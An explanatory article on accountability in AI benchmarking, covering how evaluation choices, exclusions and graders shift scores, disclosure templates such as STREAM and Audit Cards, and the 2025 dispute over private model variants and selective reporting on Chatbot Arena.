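# Accountability in AI evaluation and benchmarking

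## How an AI evaluation is made and what accountability means

AI evaluation tests artificial intelligence systems under set conditions to find out what they can do or how they behave. The most common tool is the benchmark, a set of test items with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The items may be multiple-choice chemistry questions or bugs in real software for the system to fix, and the result is usually one number, such as the percentage of items the system got right. Companies publish these numbers when they release a model, and buyers and lawmakers consult them. Several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*.

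The company or group that built an AI system (the developer) is often also the party that runs the test or judges its results (the evaluator). Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice in a workshop speech covered by Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024): "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The amount of latitude this gives a company depends on the decisions that go into a score.

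### From a question to a number

Those decisions form the evaluation pipeline, which runs from choosing what to measure to publishing a result. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) treats a score as the output of this whole pipeline, not of the model alone. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming from August 2024 until early 2026. It is a good example because several organisations have described how they ran it.

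An evaluation starts with deciding what quantity to measure. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define that quantity precisely and in advance, since the definition limits what anyone can later claim from the result. SWE-bench Verified, for example, measures the ability to fix reported faults in existing software. Benchmark authors usually write the definition, and they are tempted to choose something a machine can score easily. The developer then picks which benchmarks to feature in its announcement, so if its model programs well but reasons badly about law, it can feature only the programming results.

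Next, somebody writes or collects the items. The faults in SWE-bench came from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the human repairs and automatic tests that accompanied them. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had expert engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each problem, and kept 500. Whoever controls the items knows the answers, and a developer in that position could train its model on them. A developer could also train on public items by accident, because training data scraped from the internet may include them, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could recall details of some tasks, and it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to build.

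The evaluator then specifies the system being tested. A product name is not enough to identify it, so Carro and colleagues also list the version, means of access, settings, tools and computation budget. A programming test needs a scaffold as well, which is the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the output. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, describes its setup in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model gets a short prompt that describes the fault and instructs it not to change the tests. It also gets a command line, two editing tools, and a budget of 2 million tokens (fragments of words) of fresh text plus 20 million of stored text. It has no network access, and Epoch deletes the later history of each project so that the model cannot look up the human-written fix. When Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and limits in February 2026, performance on the same benchmark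 improved significantly.

Whoever runs the test controls these settings. Developers normally produce the scores in their own release announcements, and they can tune the prompt to their own model while giving rivals a generic one. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed thorough checking, and disclosed that the same prompt did not help its older model o3. Tuning also has a legitimate purpose, because a test measures a model's abilities poorly when the model handles the prompt badly. NAAIMES therefore permits tuning if evaluators tune on one group of items and keep another, typically 20 to 30% of the total, for the final score.

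Running an evaluation also involves choices that can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, tested one Claude model on one set of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and varied only the memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the tightest allowance. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let the model use methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software packages, which in effect made the test easier. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points unless the setups match.

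Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. A developer that runs the test five times and reports the best result can gain several points without changing its model. An outside evaluator has less control over the test conditions. It often reaches the model through a commercial access service, and Epoch AI identifies bugs and instability in those services as the largest source of evaluation errors.

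Scoring turns a model's output into passes and fails. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests, but another model often grades free-text answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on MultiChallenge, a test of instruction-following in conversation, with the benchmark's usual grader and 46.2% with a different one. OpenAI judged the second grader more accurate, but used the lower figure in its headline to stay consistent with the public leaderboard and put the higher one in a table. Benchmark authors write the scoring rule, but whoever runs the test can replace it, which in this case changed the score by almost eight points.

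The last steps in an evaluation are analysis and publication. The party that ran the test usually also decides which attempts count, how to average them, how much uncertainty to state, and whether to publish the result. It can practise selective reporting, which means running several tests or model variants and publishing only the favourable results. One safeguard is preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they begin testing.

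### One run, four scores

The choice of analysis alone can change a model's score. In a hypothetical evaluation, a model attempts 100 tasks. It passes 60, gives wrong answers on 25, and runs out of time on 10. The remaining 5 are broken, so no answer could pass them. The score is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks counted, and the evaluator chooses which tasks to count.

| Tasks counted | Calculation | Reported score |
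|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Broken tasks dropped | 60 ÷ 95 | 63.2% |
| Timeouts dropped | 60 ÷ 90 | 66.7% |
| Broken tasks and timeouts dropped | 60 ÷ 85 | 70.6% |

The model did the same work in every row. A rival model that passes 65 tasks, with all 100 counted in its published score, would score 65% and rank below the 70.6% model even though it solved five more tasks.

Dropping broken tasks from a benchmark is easy to defend, since they measure nothing, but only if the same tasks are dropped for every model. A developer that looks for defects only among the tasks its own model failed will tend to find them there, and dropping each one raises its model's score. Broken tasks are also common. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points, though the ranking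 of the systems hardly changed.

Timeouts are harder to judge. A model that takes two hours has failed if users need an answer within one, but it may have done nothing wrong if the machine was overloaded. Benchmark authors can settle the matter for everyone. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set a uniform limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach.

Developers sometimes leave tasks out of a benchmark. OpenAI reported a score of 54.6% for GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified after omitting 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its infrastructure. It added that counting them as failures would give 52.1%. OpenAI also used 477 tasks for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI uses 484. Scores published under the same benchmark name therefore came from at least four different sets of tasks. The effect on scores was probably small. Epoch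 calculates that its 16 exclusions could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved every other task and none of those. In the one case it worked out, the difference was 0.1 points. Such calculations are possible because the organizations disclosed what they had left out, and OpenAI listed all 23 tasks by name.

### The parties

Other organizations evaluate AI systems besides developers and benchmark authors. Leaderboard companies rank many developers' systems in one place. One of them runs Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers. Nonprofit evaluators such as Epoch AI run and publish their own tests. Governments have also set up institutes. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) describes CAISI's work as covering both general abilities, such as software engineering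 and mathematics, and cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that could threaten national security.

Other people rely on evaluation results they did not produce. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the technicians who build AI into other products. The group also includes regulators and members of the public affected by decisions based on scores they never see.

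One organisation may fill several of these roles. OpenAI helped to build SWE-bench Verified, ran its own models on it, published the scores and later audited the test. Model developers may also help to pay for evaluations run by others, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs.

### What it means to be accountable

A definition of accountability from the study of government is precise enough to apply to AI evaluation. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself.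 For example, an audit office exposes waste and parliament acts on it. Bovens argues that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

OpenAI's note on the 23 missing tasks was useful but falls short of this standard. The company explained its conduct to readers in general, none of whom could require it to run the tasks elsewhere or penalise it for refusing. Bovens does accept voluntary obligations and informal consequences, and bad publicity hurts a company that sells software. But publicity depends on somebody learning the facts, and a buyer who doubts a score of 70.6% has no right to ask for the records of the timeouts.

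When many people contribute to an outcome, an outsider struggles to establish who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. If the invented score misleads a buyer, the fault may lie with the author of the broken tasks, the firm whose servers were slow, or the analyst who dropped the timeouts. Each of them controlled only one step and can blame the others.

Accountability is distinct from transparency, accuracy and trust, though it is easily confused with them. A developer could post every record of its 70.6% run with the exclusions marked and then ignore all questions. It would be transparent, but the headline score would still be misleading and nobody would have reason to trust it. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. Those developers had reported accurately without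 owing anyone an explanation. Companies also kept trusting SWE-bench Verified enough to quote it as a standard measure while some of its tests were rejecting correct repairs. A developer that must privately justify its exclusions to a regulator, under threat of a fine, is accountable even if the public sees nothing and the score turns out to be wrong.

### More information or different control

There are two kinds of remedy, add-on disclosure and redesign. Add-on disclosure means publishing more about an evaluation without changing who controls its steps. In the invented case, the developer would publish all four scores and name the tasks it dropped, perhaps in a standard documentation format. Redesign changes who controls the steps, or the rules they follow, so that some abuses become impossible or visible. Someone other than the developer would decide before the run how to treat timeouts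 and broken tasks, and might also run the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a step of this kind by the US government, a programme begun in July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen.

Disclosure takes little effort and is sometimes enough, as the 23 tasks show. Epoch's finding on GPQA is also evidence against assuming that developers habitually inflate their scores, although a question-and-answer test has far fewer settings to adjust than a programming test. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, treats disclosure mainly as a means to accountability, and cites a warning that disclosure requirements without consequences can be a "decoy". In *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco go further and argue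 that AI measurement is subject to the same competitive pressures as the products it measures, so better tests will not be enough and the institutions that run them must also change.

Redesign moves power to another party, which can also make mistakes or depend on sponsors, and somebody has to pay for the work. Whether it is worthwhile, or publishing more would be enough, depends largely on what disclosure leaves hidden. A complete account of one run lets a reader recompute 60% from 70.6%, but it does not reveal four earlier runs that the developer never mentioned. An outsider can learn of those only from the developer or from a record that the developer does not control.

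## What disclosure adds to an existing evaluation

Most proposals for add-on disclosure are templates for a document that accompanies a result. They build on model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as short fact sheets about a model and its intended uses. Many developers now publish them. Newer templates describe the evaluation instead of the model, and each focuses on a different part of the evaluation process.

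### Three reporting formats

The most demanding reporting template, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers only benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat that the test relates to, how its authors built and graded it, how the evaluators prompted the model, how the model performed, how humans performed, and what the developer concluded. Meeting the minimum for a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller version earns a whole point. For example, the minimum on test size is to state how many items the model attempted. A developer that used only part of a test must also give the test's full length and explain how it chose the part. The developer must include all of this in its own report on the model, so that readers find the evidence in one place. It may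 leave out details that would help an attacker, provided that an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen them and confirms this in the report.

STREAM deals much less with the people who ran the test, who are the focus of *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The six parts of an audit card cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and how others can review it. The integrity part includes how the developer chose and paid the auditors and whether they signed non-disclosure agreements. In every part, the auditors also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. The card covers method in less detail and refers auditors to other guidance for that.

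Somebody has to fill in both templates, and evaluators have often ignored such forms. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore extracts most of the information from material that evaluators have already published. The framework covers five stages of an evaluation: design, preparation, execution, later use and maintenance, and publication. The test results come from a shared database that *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced. Its converters turn leaderboards and the logs of three widely used testing programs into a single format that records who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. A second tool, Auto-BenchmarkCards, uses a language model to write a description of each benchmark from its paper and online files, and then checks the facts. The system also has to match names, since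 different sources may call the same model "gpt-4" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

Evaluation Cards then runs four checks on each result. It flags missing settings that a reader would need to repeat the test, and counts how many of 28 documentation fields are filled in. It shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and warns readers when scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%. According to Batzner and colleagues, the model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in one set of results and 48.8 in another. The two evaluators had used different testing programs. The database keeps both scores, along with the information that explains the gap.

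### An audit card for one evaluation

In the hypothetical evaluation described earlier, a model passed 60 of 100 programming tasks, but its developer reported 70.6%. An audit card for that evaluation might look like the one below. Its other details are also invented.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditors | Four of the developer's engineers, who also helped to build the model |
| Scope | Version 2.1 of the model, with a command line; the result expires at the next update |
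| Method | One attempt at each of 100 tasks; automatic tests decide whether it passes |
| Access and resources | Full access to the model; two days of work; one hour of computing per task |
| Integrity | The developer chose and paid the engineers |
| Review | Nobody outside the team checked the result; readers can send corrections by email |
| Justification | The score leaves out 5 broken tasks and 10 timeouts, which the team blames on slow servers |
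| Assumption | Success on these tasks predicts success on customers' code |
| Limitation | The team ran the test only once |

A buyer who had seen only the headline now knows that the model's builders tested it and left out 15 tasks. The buyer can question the specific claim about slow servers, work out the 60% pass rate, and estimate its unstated uncertainty. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that interests the buyer, the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a pass rate of 0.6 on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The rival model's 65% lies inside that range, so these figures do not show which model is better.

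A less forthcoming team could have written "standard procedure" in the method row. That would be harder under STREAM, because the team would have to state that it scored 85 of 100 tasks and explain the choice. McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could easily extend STREAM beyond chemistry and biology. Evaluation Cards would flag that the table omits the limit on the length of the model's output and the temperature setting, which controls how much its answers vary at random.

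### What published reports leave out

Real reports usually lack the entries that make this example informative. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Eighteen discussed limitations, but only seven described the auditors' access or resources. Three covered integrity, mostly by describing contracts with the people who provided human scores for comparison. No report explained what would make its findings obsolete.

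Developers do better on the technical side, though unevenly. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these three partly for their detail, and all three were published before STREAM. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, while none met the other seven. For instance, no report gave a sample question or fully described how the evaluators prompted the model.

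One of their cases shows how much a test's format can affect the results. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test in which the models had to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran it in its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used but had not explained that this format might hide a difference in ability, which matters in a test of dangerous knowledge.

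The largest survey, by Ghosh and colleagues, covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none. However, a blank in the database does not prove that the evaluator withheld the information, which may be in a document that the tools did not read. This is a bigger problem for the survey's finding that the median benchmark had entries in only 10.7% of the documentation fields. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the low median partly reflects that tool's coverage.

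Benchmark papers also leave out error bars. *FlyAOC* (2026) names five influential tests of AI agents, including SWE-bench, whose papers reported scores without confidence intervals, and attributes this to the cost of running the tests.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored the detail of reporting from 0 to 3 on a different set of topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. Across 186 reports that developers published with their models, the average was 0.77, against 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. Part of this gap arises because the researchers found outside studies by searching for these topics, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped. The method is less likely to explain their finding that reporting has declined, because that finding compares developers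 with their own earlier work. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in detail for its first two Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

### From publication to better conduct

Filling these gaps through disclosure is useful only if five conditions all hold: the developer publishes the right facts, the facts are true, someone competent reads them, that person can act on them, and the developer changes its conduct in response. Defenders of disclosure also argue that it is cheap and quick, requires no new institution, and provides information that every stronger remedy needs. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, calls good reporting a prerequisite for informed decisions and meaningful oversight.

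Templates help most with getting the right facts published. Anyone who compares a report with a template can see whether the temperature or the confidence interval is missing. But templates don't reveal results that developers leave out. STREAM covers how many times the evaluators ran a test, but a developer can answer truthfully for the model it released and never mention the variants it tested and dropped, as happened on Chatbot Arena. With a preregistered plan, readers would know which results to expect, but no entry in Ghosh and colleagues' collection linked to one. Readers can seldom check a result against a second source either, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in that collection had results from only one party.

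Developers can also stop publishing facts they used to share. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on how much they disclose, has tracked six companies since 2023. The two that scored highest in 2023 scored lowest in 2025. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies had stopped reporting environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Governments are now making some disclosure compulsory. According to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice require developers to report on risks from models they use internally. But such rules help only with the facts they name. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed in 2025, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of an evaluation and only two about the auditors' access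 and resources.

False entries are harder to detect than missing ones. The software that checks new records for Every Eval Ever can confirm that required fields are present and correctly formatted, but it cannot verify that anyone ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years. Staufer and colleagues accept that auditors' statements are difficult to verify, but point out that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and legal action. Disclosure supports an investigation by providing a precise statement to test, but does not replace it.

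Detailed records make some errors easier to find. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests and compared the results question by question with those published by HELM, a public testing project. On one reasoning test, the published answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero. The rerun produced real answers and slightly higher scores. A reader who saw only the average would have taken the zero for a lack of ability. The researchers could run these models on their own computers, which is impossible with most commercial models. EvalEval, the research coalition behind the database, also lets readers report wrong numbers if they can supply a source.

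Even accurate reports are useful only if readers have the time and knowledge to use them. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level, and that other evaluators get more use out of them. Inconsistent layouts also make documentation harder to read. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 smaller model cards, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Their automatic system can do some of the reading, and it checked the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Evaluation Cards has a mode for non-specialists that replaces a list of missing settings with a plain statement that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

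These tools are better at finding missing information than at preventing misinterpretation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. California required companies testing them on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. People used the figures to rank the companies, although the state had warned that they were not designed for this. Companies chose their own routes and vehicles, so a low disengagement rate could mean a better system or easier roads, and a ranking based on correct figures could still be wrong. On the general problem, NTIA cites Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who describe ten limits of transparency, including that it can favour seeing over understanding.

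Another limit on their list is that transparency can be disconnected from power, as when the buyer in the example cannot make the developer report the lower score. NTIA's warning about disclosure as a "decoy" came from Generally Intelligent, an AI company that responded to its public consultation. The Cordell Institute, a centre for law and policy, argued in its response that audits and certifications achieve little unless people also have strong, enforceable rights. Mozilla warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make its system look better or safer than it is. NTIA recommended compulsory audits for high-risk systems, whereas Evaluation Cards is designed only to provide information. It gives no grades, sets no pass mark and imposes no penalty beyond showing what is missing. Its defenders can answer that a regulator needs evidence before it can use its powers, and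 that a large customer needs no legal power to buy from a competitor, although this second reply requires a competitor that discloses more.

The evidence that disclosure changes developers' conduct is mixed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports on models were becoming more detailed, while Reuel and colleagues measured a decline in reporting on social impacts. These findings can both be true, because developers have different reasons to report on weapons risks and on carbon emissions. One developer told Reuel and colleagues in an interview that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation, and that the company downplayed bias in the current political climate. A developer that voluntarily publishes a bad result also invites criticism that a silent competitor avoids. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection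 for developers that report in good faith.

The defenders' claim that disclosure takes little work holds up fairly well. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their standard and found that many criteria need only a few sentences. An outside evaluator with a short deadline may still have to take that time from testing, as Staufer and colleagues concede. The claim that stronger remedies depend on disclosure also has good support. Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they need the developer's records to find out how much computing power it used, or how many data workers it employed and in which countries. Sometimes the developer lacks the information too. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some suppliers of computing power will not reveal even the zip code of their data centre, which makes a model's environmental impact harder to estimate.

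## Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Disclosure templates miss unpublished model variants. In 2025, a group of researchers publicly documented such variants on Chatbot Arena, by then the standard public ranking of AI models. The site's operator, LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026, disputed much of their analysis.

### From votes to ratings

Anyone can type a question into Chatbot Arena. As its founders explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), two anonymous models answer, the visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names. New questions arrive every day, so developers have no fixed test to prepare for.

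A simple percentage of wins would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports rankings. It gives every AI model a positive number, its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

*P*(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A model of strength 3 should therefore win three out of four votes against a model of strength 1. The site's software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts them to the chess rating scale as 400 × log₁₀(strength) plus a constant. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes against its rival, and a model with a 10-point lead should win just over 51%.

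The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them. But the votes must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance, and the kinds of questions must stay much the same over time.

### The 2025 investigation

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about 2 million battles, the site's term for paired comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. LMArena's public data left out battles involving unreleased models, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had built them, and attributed a model to a developer when it consistently gave the same name. Models can misidentify their developer, so the resulting counts are approximate.

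Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and also that the study grew out of a complaint in November 2024, when they asked LMArena why a Cohere model appeared in so few battles. Cohere had an interest in the result, but through Cohere the researchers also had evidence that outsiders lacked, including 197,217 conversations that the site had sent to the company's models.

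Singh and colleagues' main finding in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that LMArena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, told them the ratings, and published ratings only for models that later became public. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and the start-up Reka had one, while academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

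Meta entered a different model on Chatbot Arena from the one the public could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, April 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection and promised to add the public version to the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers received far more data than others. Each battle sends a user's question to the companies whose models answer it, and a developer can use those questions to improve its next model. By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Developers with more private variants collected more questions, but LMArena also selected some developers' models for battles more often. The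 highest share of battles in a single day was 34% for a model from Google or OpenAI, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka.

LMArena also almost stopped showing some models to voters, without telling their developers. The researchers found 205 such models, though LMArena listed only 47 as retired. Removal affected 80% of proprietary models and 87 to 89% of open ones. A retired model keeps a rating based on old questions, and the questions changed over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The researchers did not establish how much retirements had changed the real ranking.

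Finally, they tested whether training on the site's data would help a developer. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, did not improve with more Arena data. They were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

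### How choosing the best variant raises a score

Private testing lets a developer profit from luck. Suppose it enters *N* variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of μ. Each measured rating misses μ by a random amount, because each variant meets different voters and questions. Let σ be the standard error of one rating, and assume that the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, the published figure will on average be

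μ + σ × *e*(*N*)

where *e*(*N*) is the expected value of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution. The probability that one draw falls below a value *z* is Φ(*z*), so the probability that all *N* do is Φ(*z*)ᴺ. Averaging over that distribution gives

*e*(*N*) = ∫ *z* · *N* · φ(*z*) · Φ(*z*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*z*

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral covers all values of *z*. For two variants the answer is 1/√π, or 0.56. Larger numbers need a computer.

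| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |

The 5 points in the last column come from LMArena's own estimate. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and dividing 11 by 2.25 gives a standard error of 4.9. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a figure of similar size. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents with well-known ratings, the standard error after *n* decisive votes is about 347/√*n*, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Ties reduce it somewhat.

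A 10-point advantage changes few votes, but it can change a model's rank because many models have similar ratings. The first few variants bring most of the benefit. A developer with 10 variants gets about three quarters of the advantage that a developer with 27 gets.

Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect. LMArena objected that their simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width they had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by LMArena, reported an effect ten times smaller in its own simulation of identical submissions. The revised paper by Singh and colleagues simulates votes and reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary in the same section gives about 100 points from 10. The measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points for the best of 20 variants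 to score 50 points above the average. Chance alone does not produce that much spread after 3,000 votes, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the variants. LMArena was right that selecting among equally good variants cannot produce gains of 50 or 100 points under its normal conditions.

The researchers had also tried the strategy on the site itself, by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. LMArena was right that it was noise, since the intervals imply a standard error of about 15 points for the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this does not refute the researchers' argument, because a developer that can publish the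 higher score and withhold the lower one benefits from that noise.

### What fresh votes correct

LMArena's strongest point is that the luck does not last. The selected variant was lucky with its early voters, but new voters have no reason to favour it. If a developer chose the variant after *m* votes and the site then adds *f* fresh ones, the pooled rating is roughly an average of the two groups, and the remaining bias is

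σ × *e*(*N*) × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

With LMArena's figures, the 11-point bias falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1.1 after 27,000, so it is largest at launch, when a new model's rank attracts the most attention. Before the dispute, LMArena announced a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing. At that point the standard error would be about 6 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 12 points too high.

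The site could also remove the bias immediately by discarding the votes from the private period, although the rating would be less precise until enough new votes arrived. It has rescored at least one model on recent votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2026 several leaderboards began to count only votes from 1 July onwards for Claude Fable 5.

Fresh votes do not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between variants. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the best measured rating will exceed the average by about *e*(*N*) × √(σ² + τ²), but only a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that excess is luck. For example, if τ is 10 points and σ is 5, the best of 27 variants will appear about 22 points above the average. About 4.5 of those points are luck and will fade, while the other 18 will remain because new voters also prefer that variant.

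Cohere's second experiment on the site fits this description. The company entered two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, and they scored 1097 and 1059. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers describe the two scores as the highest and lowest the models obtained.

LMArena regards such gains as a benefit, arguing that testing before release helps developers find the variant people like best, The Decoder reported. This is a good defence if every developer can do the same and voters' taste is a fair guide to quality. It is weaker if one developer tries 27 variants and a rival whose models are typically better enters only one. The first developer can then finish ahead, as Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation.

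Gains from training on the site's data also persist, because the model has become better at what Arena voters ask. Keeping questions hidden, a common safeguard on other tests, cannot prevent this, because a model has to receive a question to answer it. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. On the Arena's scale, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent is worth about 200 points, far more than any gain from luck in the table. LMArena objected that the experiment did not measure a gain on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, with no human votes. The researchers had already cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the Arena's rankings. But that correlation describes models in general, and might not hold for one trained specifically on Arena conversations.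 The experiment showed that the data helps on questions of this type, but the size of the gain among human voters remains unknown.

### Access and policy

LMArena also objected on grounds of fairness, denying that it gave large companies special treatment. It said any developer could test as many variants as it liked if the site had capacity, and that large laboratories entered more because they built more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had counted four Cohere models on the main leaderboard, which they described as part of their experiments, whereas LMArena's total includes image models. LMArena's figures weaken the claim that it shut Cohere out, but they do not explain why no academic laboratory had a private model on the site. The researchers inferred that only some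 developers knew private testing was possible.

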